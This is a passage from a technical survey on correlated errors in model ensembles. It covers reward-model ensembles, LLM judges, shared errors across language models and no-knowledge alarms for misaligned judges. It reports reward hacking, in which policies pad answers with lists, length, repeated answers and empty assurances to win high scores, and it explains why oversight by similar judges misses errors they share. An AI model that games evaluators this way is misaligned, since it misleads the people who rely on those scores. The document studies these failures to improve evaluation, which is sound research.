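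This seems to matter more than whether a model uses images or a latent state. Vakalis found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.776 for TD-MPC2, which also plans in a latent space, and 0.417 for LeWorldModel, which learns from video. The tests included both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so part of each correlation may come from distinguishing one kind from the other. A model of physical states can also fail as Dreamer does. The warehouse robot's models predict that it will stop after about 2 m, as it did in every dry-floor run from that speed. If the robot planned its next move from that predicted stop, the plan would start from a familiar state while the robot was still sliding.

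One remedy is to add a penalty for distance from the training data. For Vakalis's five cheetah predictors, combining distance with disagreement improved the ranking of errors by 0.024. The same combination, applied unchanged to the other two kinds of model, did slightly worse than disagreement alone, with correlations of 0.756 and 0.388. Lu and colleagues observed that a model can be accurate far from its data, so distance is an imperfect substitute for error. Distance also can't reveal the late part of a drifting rollout. By step 3, for example, the toy robot's imagined lean of 2.5° is well inside the training data.

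An agent that has begun to act can compare its predictions with what happens. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) found that in a simulated lunar lander, this comparison separated faults from normal operation better than ensemble disagreement did, but usually raised the alarm later. An agent cannot check an imagined rollout this way, because it has to act before it can observe the result.

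## What happens when outputs are selected for a high score from an ensemble of evaluators?

Developers often generate many answers with a language model and keep those that an ensemble of evaluators scores highest. This favours answers that the evaluators overrate, just as a planning agent's search for a high predicted return favours plans that its model overrates. Some of these answers lead all the evaluators to make the same error, so disagreement between their scores doesn't reveal it.

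### Two ways to optimize against a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_2 \text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

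A difference of 1 between two answers' scores corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Two reward models can therefore use different zero points and seem to disagree even when they rank every answer alike. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a training term that pulls the scores towards zero.

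The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, called the policy, so that it produces high-scoring answers by itself. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together.

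Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the original model gives. With $n=64$, the distribution of selected answers diverges from the original by at most 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning can diverge much further and make answers that the original model almost never gave common. With either method, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

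### Which errors survive the selection

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score three answers, and the multiple is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
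|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 14, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 0.3 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

If A and B are the only candidates, the mean picks B because one member greatly overrates it. The other two rules correctly pick A. When C is added, all three rules pick it. C is the worst answer, but the members agree perfectly on its score.

A larger search is more likely to find an answer like C. If one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, the ensemble would look almost flawless on randomly chosen answers, but the chance that at least one such answer appears is 0.4% among 4 candidates and 63% among 1,000.

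### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much diversity among reward models helps. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different seeds for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that the source article supports.

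On ordinary test pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when they chose the best of 64 summaries. Two models with the same pretraining seed chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining seeds did so only 26% of the time.

The scores of the chosen summaries also show how much error the models shared. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 with the model used to choose it, 2.63 with models that had the same pretraining, and 2.35 with models that had different pretraining. The gain over a random summary was therefore almost nine tenths as large when measured with models from the same pretraining run, but about three quarters as large with models from other runs. An error common to all 25 models would have raised all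 three scores, so even the lowest may be too high.

Next came ensembles of five. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble start from one pretrained copy, while those of a pretraining ensemble start from five different copies. A larger T5 reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with one from the policy before selection:

| Evaluator that chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
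| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

How the scores were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. For the pretraining ensemble, win rates were between 88.3% and 89.5% whether the rule was the median, the lowest score or the mean minus the standard deviation. The larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, also preferred outputs chosen by the ensembles to those chosen by single models, but its judgments revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

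Stronger optimization with reinforcement learning could also make summaries worse when an ensemble supplied the reward, though by less than with a single model. With the smallest reward models, reducing the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger T5 model's score for the policy's summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model and from −0.34 to −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble.

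Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for features that became much more common during reinforcement learning against medium-sized reward models. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single member produced about the same share of lists for three of the five members, so a bias shared by most members was enough to dominate the mean.

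Training against the ensemble doubled the length of Reddit summaries and of the longest passage copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the policy's summaries were far longer than either the preferred or the rejected ones. Training for factual support instead made news summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has less room for error. Training against any single member had the same effect on summaries. These counts show that the policies exaggerated features the members rewarded, but they don't measure how much readers would have disliked the results.

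Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that in reward hacking, the policy moves far from the preference data, into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Imagined rollouts, by contrast, can hide errors by drifting back to familiar states.

### An experiment in which ensembles worked

Coste and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion. They treated the judgments of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth and used them to label pairs of answers. They flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, using the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds.

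With best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented over-optimization even at 12,500 answers per prompt. Using the mean score led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small divergence penalty, with $\beta=0.01$. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced the quality of the answers.

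The better result seems likely to come from the source of the labels. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour long answers or lists, whereas human choices may favour them slightly, and every member can learn to exaggerate that preference. Greater diversity cannot explain the result, because the members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A weaker search cannot explain it either, since Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 answers.

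The variance among the members' scores supports this explanation. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean score by reinforcement learning increased this variance by a factor of about 2.5. When the reward included a variance penalty, the increase was only about 20%. Much of the error that the policy exploited therefore differed between members, and a penalty on disagreement can discourage the policy from exploiting that kind of error.

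The two experiments also judged real improvement differently. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the reference, so if that model overrated long answers, longer answers counted as real improvements. Counting lists and characters directly can reveal such a bias even when the reference model has the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at every penalty weight, while Coste and colleagues tracked scores over a fixed number of steps. Some of the policies in the Coste experiment might have exploited the ensemble more with further training.

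### How the overstatement grows with the search

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much an ensemble can overstate the quality of the answer it selects. For candidate $k$, let $z_k$ be the error of the ensemble's average score, apart from an offset $\bar b$ that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Let $K$ be the number of candidates. If the errors are normally distributed, $v$ is the variance of $z_k$ across candidates. More generally, $v$ is a number large enough that, for every $t$,

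$$\mathbb E\bigl[e^{tz_k}\bigr]\le e^{t^2v/2}$$

This condition rules out errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of all $K$ errors, so for any positive $t$

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\max_k z_k\bigr]\le\frac1t\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\bigl[e^{tz_k}\bigr]\le\frac{\ln K}{t}+\frac{tv}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$. The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest one, which gives

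$$\mathbb E[\text{overstatement}]\le\bar b+\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

With $v=1$ and no offset, the limit is 1.67 for 4 candidates and 3.72 for 1,000, so searching 250 times as many candidates multiplies the limit by only 2.2. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best candidate, is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. This second limit does not depend on the offset, because the offset does not affect which candidate is selected.

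Adding members lowers the limit only by reducing $v$. In the earlier example with a shared variance of 1 and a member-specific variance of 0.1, five members give $v=1.02$ and a limit of 3.75 for 1,000 candidates. One hundred members lower the limit only to 3.72. Without the shared error, five members would have a limit of 0.53.

Selection also changes which errors the winning answer contains. Suppose that across answers, true quality has a variance of 1, the shared error and each member-specific error each have a variance of 0.5, and all are normal and independent. The table shows what to expect from the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, measured from the average answer.

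| Members | True quality | Shared error | Average member-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.01 |

Adding members to the ensemble improves the selected answer. But as the member-specific errors average out, the shared error has more influence on which answer is selected, so that answer has a larger shared error. With five members, the expected disagreement about the selected answer is 0.40, the same as for a randomly chosen answer. Penalizing disagreement would not reduce the shared error in this example, because the two are independent.

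The limit applies most directly to best-of-n sampling, where the candidates come from a fixed distribution. It applies to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors still satisfy the condition after every adaptation. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the policy to answers on which the errors are larger than $v$ implies.

### Measurements with real reward models

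Afrin and Shihab checked the limit with two reward models on 120 prompts, using a stronger reward model as the reference. The largest error in the mean score averaged 0.17 among 2 answers and 1.02 among 32, well below the limits of 0.98 and 2.20 calculated from the measured variance.

In a larger audit, the evaluators came from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families, and a Llama reward model was the reference. Two small language models each generated 32 answers per prompt. When the panel grew from one evaluator to four, the overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality relative to the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Each panel size had a different mix of evaluators, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

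Another audit avoided this problem by testing every combination of five evaluators on 120 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Each problem had 32 candidate solutions, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. The candidate with the highest average score across all five evaluators was correct for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% when using only the evaluator that had done best on separate data. Ranking candidates by their lowest score and penalizing disagreement each reached 10.8%, one problem more than averaging.

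Across all the combinations, ensembles of five evaluators chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The ensembles still missed most of the correct solutions. Only 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

Using the limit as a guarantee requires an upper bound on $v$. The scores alone cannot provide this bound because $v$ includes the shared error. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate this bound from 80 problems with known answers, but the statistical uncertainty was too large for the result to be informative. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs of solutions.

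### Language models as evaluators

Developers can also have a language model judge answers instead of training a reward model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K this way. An evaluator read each solution and a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when it was trained with the true answers.

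With much longer training, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed as before.

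Averaging logarithms already gives a dissenting evaluator a lot of weight. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. A wrong solution therefore earns a reward near the maximum only if all four give "Yes" a high probability. According to Rentschler and Roberts, the policy again found templates that most of the evaluators rated highly.

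Information from outside the evaluators worked better. Accuracy remained stable through the longer training when the self-evaluating model could see the true answer in 10% of its evaluations, and declined only slightly when it could see the answer in 1%.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a case where disagreement between evaluators was useful during training. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. Training with the average of the two scores gave 0.307 on the HealthBench benchmark, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347.

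This filter cannot remove a preference that both judges share. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, training with either judge alone lengthened the average answer from 1,610 characters to 3,016 with Gemini and 4,260 with DeepSeek. HealthBench scores also came from a language model, GPT-4o mini, which may share some of the judges' preferences.

A shared error can also make evaluators reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Lenient judges accepted too many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. The stricter judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia.

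The 750 training questions included only twelve former capitals that the model already knew. To test their influence, Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. When all twelve answers were accepted, a Llama model later refused to name 31% of the former capitals it had known, measured on questions outside the training set. The figure rose to 97% when all twelve were rejected.

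A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the trained models refused questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but mostly made the same mistakes. In a comparison of four of them, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The models refused fewer questions of other kinds, so overall accuracy and the share of "I don't know" answers did not reveal the loss.

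## How often are different language models wrong together?

Strict judges from different developers mostly rejected the same correct answers about former capitals. That was one narrow topic, but several studies have counted shared errors across many language models and thousands of questions. When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, but not always, so comparing models can reveal some errors that repeated samples from one model do not.

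### Sampling one model and comparing several

A user can ask one model the same question fifty times, or ask several models once each. Write the error of sample $k$ from model $m$ on one question as a sum of three parts:

$$e_{mk}=a+b_m+u_{mk}$$

Here $a$ is the error common to all the models, $b_m$ is the error model $m$ adds in every sample, and $u_{mk}$ varies from sample to sample. Differences between samples of one model depend only on $u$, while differences between models depend on both $b$ and $u$. In both cases $a$ cancels.

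In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, and measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the correlation between errors was 0.906 for two samples from the same model and 0.591 for two samples from different models. If all the models had the same error variance, about 59% of it would be common to them all, 32% specific to one model and 9% specific to one sample.

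Averaging thirty samples from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the samples had erred in random directions on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this trend explained a median of only 17% of the variance in the errors that a model repeated across its samples. In another test, copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own. Two rounds of revision cut the spread of the answers by 93% but left the repeated error almost unchanged. An alarm based on the spread would therefore have stopped triggering even though the answers were not much better.

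A model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 samples that a university class had collected. On the GPQA science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

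Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although both figures are uncertain with so few questions. Shuffling can reveal a preference for an option's position that repeating the same prompt would miss.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats in every sample stay as common or become more common. The repeated errors often differ between models, which is the main reason to compare several.

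### How often two wrong models give the same answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers behind two leaderboards to measure how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer. They counted matches only on questions that both models got wrong. This prevents two accurate models from appearing similar just because both are usually right.

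When two of the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. Among the 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%. Most of its questions had ten options, and the chance rate, which is $1/(k-1)$ for a question with $k$ options, averaged 12.7%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

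In a regression on pairs of HuggingFace models, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. For two HELM models from different developers, the regression predicts a match rate of 52% if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy, 60% if both are average, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above. Many HELM models are proprietary, so the regression could not include their architectures. Part of the apparent effect of accuracy may come from undisclosed similarities between the best models.

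Random choice among the wrong options is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose that models that fail a question choose one wrong option 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Two such models would give the same answer in 0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 53.5% of the cases where both are wrong, even if they chose independently.

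In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, Ding used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters when it is wrong.

| Comparison | Joint errors | Same wrong answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models on HELM (Kim and colleagues) | varies by pair | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on HuggingFace (Kim and colleagues) | varies by pair | 42% | 13% |
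| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ding) | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (Ding) | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus is not statistically significant.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) correct directly for tempting wrong options. They tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question cluster on the same option. Pairs averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than this estimate predicts and 1 is the maximum.

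Shared errors can be common even though that excess is modest. When all the models choose the same wrong option, an alarm based on disagreement doesn't go off, whatever made the option tempting, so the uncorrected match rate is more relevant to such an alarm. The corrected score is more useful for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike.

Tieman and Markou also tried to find such pairs without an answer key. They compressed two models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts together to measure how many text patterns the models shared beyond using the same characters. The average score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made little difference, with scores of 0.139 and 0.141 at the two extremes.

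### Do better models make more similar errors?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models are more alike. Their similarity measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

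The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $k$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, the score is 0.147/0.347 = 0.42.

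Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

CAPA doesn't measure how many shared errors comparing the models' answers would miss. The two models in the example might both be right on the same 80% of the questions and give different wrong answers to the rest, so comparing them would reveal every error. Or they might both be right on 70%, give the same wrong answer on 10%, and disagree on the remaining 20%, with one right and one wrong. The score is 0.42 in both cases, but in the second the comparison misses the shared errors on 10% of the questions.

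Similarity also distorts evaluations in which one model grades another without an answer key. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after correcting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen when a judge compares answers with its own, because it then marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

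### What shared errors do to a vote

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Bugaud calculated from the full table of correlations that the errors varied in only about 2.86 independent ways. The formula given earlier would give an even lower effective number of models, about 1.8. These correlations measure whether models tended to miss the same questions, not whether they gave the same wrong answers.

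A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best model alone. On 7.1% of the questions, the best model was wrong and at least one other model was right. The vote got 31% of these right, which added about 2.2 points to its score. On another 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it, which subtracted about 2.0 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

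Manrique and colleagues give no chance baseline for the 87%, and that baseline could be high. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models guessing at random would average 67%. Comparing the vote with the best model understates the value of voting. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, so the vote, at 84%, was about ten points better than a typical model. But if their errors were independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, and that gap is strong evidence that the models fail together.

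Faulty questions can cause some shared errors. One legal question had an inconsistent answer option, and others referred to a document that the models did not receive. An incorrect answer key makes every model that answers correctly appear to make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key for their numerical questions and flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error had another cause.

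Yes-or-no questions leave the least room for disagreement, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on ten features of 300 writing systems. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items (5.7%).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions about real events. It cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Some of the correlation comes from chance in the events themselves. If two models forecast a 60% chance of rain and it stays dry, both have an error of 0.6, even if 60% was the best possible forecast.

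### When another model reveals a confident error

All these overlaps are partial. On HELM, two models give different answers to 40% of the questions they both get wrong. When only one of them is wrong, their answers always differ.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether such differences reveal errors that one model repeats across samples. Let $s$ measure how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the model under test and $q$ an answer from another model. Their measure of cross-model disagreement is

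$$U=\mathbb E[s(r,r')]-\mathbb E[s(r,q)]$$

Suppose a model answers "Lyon" in every sample, so the similarity among its answers is 1. Of four other models, one also answers "Lyon" and three name other cities. If different cities count as completely dissimilar, the average similarity between the first model's answers and the others' is 0.25, and $U$ is 0.75. If all four answer "Lyon", $U$ is 0, whether or not Lyon is correct.

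Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers, each with 7–9 billion parameters, on ten tasks that included factual questions, translation and summaries. They selected the 5% of cases in which a model's own samples varied least. Among these, the models disagreed with each other significantly more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Disagreement between models added less information when a model's own samples already varied a lot.

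Adding disagreement between samples from one model to disagreement between models gave the best results. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the error rate was averaged as a system withheld more and more of its most uncertain answers. This average was 25% when variation between samples determined which answers to withhold, 34% when cross-model disagreement did, and 21% when their sum did. The sum had the lowest average on all ten tasks, using the same number of samples as the single-model method.

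The method also worked for larger models. With it, the chance that a wrong answer from GPT-4o looked more uncertain than a correct one rose from 59% to 70% on a set of short factual questions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 53% to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Cross-model disagreement identified errors best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right, because correct answers to those tasks are similar and wrong ones can vary. It did badly on news summaries because one article can have many different good summaries. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that it will also underestimate uncertainty if all the models have similar training data or biases.

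### Why a difference can be safer than a level

Some shared errors disappear when estimating a difference. *Wrong Together* tested this with six language-model simulators of survey respondents, using 60 questions and 12 countries. A level is the share of people in one country who choose an option, and a contrast is the difference between two countries' shares.

Suppose 40% of people in Kenya and 30% in Japan choose an option, and the simulators' average is 15 points too high for both. The predicted levels, 55% and 45%, are wrong, but the predicted difference of 10 points is correct. In general, let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the true shares, $a$ the shared error that is the same in both countries, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the shared errors specific to each:

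$$(\theta_1+a+p_1)-(\theta_2+a+p_2)=(\theta_1-\theta_2)+(p_1-p_2)$$

The constant error $a$ cancels, but the country-specific errors remain. If the simulators were 15 points too high for Kenya and 5 points too high for Japan, they would predict a difference of 20 points when the true difference was 10, and they could all agree on the wrong figure.

Most of the error that the simulators shared (58% of the total variance) was constant in this way. The study counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points from the human result. The simulators disagreed more on an invalid contrast than on a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for levels. Variation between samples of a single simulator was much less useful. For five of the six simulators, it was higher for an invalid contrast than for a valid one only 51–58% of the time, while disagreement across simulators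 was higher 75–80% of the time on the same estimates.

Cancellation alone cannot explain the 87%. The simulator-specific errors average to zero by definition, so any error left in the average contrast is shared. Disagreement predicted that error only because, on these questions, the shared error tended to be larger where the simulators differed more. An alarm based on disagreement depends on this empirical link, which could be weaker for other questions or countries.

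The constant error can also be estimated from human answers. The study calculated each question's average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error in the predicted levels for those five countries from 0.194 to 0.129, while subtracting the average errors of unrelated questions raised it to 0.246. After the correction, disagreement was no better at identifying the invalid levels.

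Even for contrasts, low disagreement was only weak evidence that a contrast was valid. Sending the fifth of contrasts with the most disagreement to human respondents would have lowered the invalid share of the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%. These percentages exclude the roughly half of contrasts that were too uncertain to classify.

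## How much should agreement raise confidence?

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Agreement can still be evidence that their answer is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the models are both right compared with how often they are both wrong.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two models disagree on a share $d$ of the questions. At least one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ must satisfy

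$$\frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{2}\ \ge\ \frac d2$$

Disagreement between human experts also sets a lower limit on their average error rate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that human experts agree with one another about 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbot answers. If every comparison has a correct verdict, two experts who differ on 20% of them have an average error rate of at least 10%. Their agreement rate gives no useful upper limit, because even experts who always agreed could be wrong every time.

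*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build an alarm that needs no answer key. The user sets a minimum standard for the judges, and a program checks every possible composition of the key. If no composition would let all the judges meet the standard, at least one of them must fall short.

For example, two judges each accept or reject the same 100 answers, and each must recognize more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones. The first judge accepts 90 answers and the second accepts 10. The second can meet the standard only if fewer than 20 answers are good, and the first, which rejects only 10, can meet it only if fewer than 20 are bad. With 100 answers, these conditions cannot both be true, so the alarm goes off, although it does not show which judge is at fault.

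The alarm misses many smaller conflicts. In an example from Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, one classifier chooses the first label 60 times out of 100 and another chooses it 20 times. Suppose the classifiers are judges, the first label means "accept", and 30 of the 100 answers are good. The first judge could accept all 30 good answers and reject 40 of the 70 bad ones, while the second could accept 20 of the good ones and reject all the bad ones. Both would meet the standard, so the alarm would not go off even though the judges disagree on at least 40 answers.

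The same check exposes a mistake in *No-Knowledge Alarms*. The paper reports that the alarm goes off for two judges of 25 MT-Bench comparisons when the standard is 50% accuracy on each kind of verdict. But an answer key with 6 wins for the first chatbot, 16 for the second and 3 ties would put both judges above 60% on every kind, so the alarm should not have gone off.

A version that uses only each judge's totals also misses some complete disagreements. If one judge accepts 50 of 100 answers and the other accepts only the remaining 50, their totals are identical. Comparing their verdicts answer by answer reveals the conflict. Exactly one judge is right about each good answer, so they cannot both recognize more than half of the good answers. Corrada-Emmanuel also describes this stronger version.

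No version of the alarm can go off when the judges give identical verdicts, because those verdicts could all be correct, and every judge would then meet any standard. This holds even if the judges are all wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend ensembles large enough that a few members are more likely to fail than all of them at once. A larger ensemble gives less protection when its members' errors are correlated, as they are among language models.

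### Why a larger unanimous panel can be less reliable

To treat agreement as evidence, we need a model of how the members fail. Suppose that on 1% of yes-or-no questions all the members give the wrong answer together. On the other 99%, each member errs independently with probability 0.2. If $c$ is the probability of a common failure, $e$ the independent error rate and $J$ the number of members, the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is

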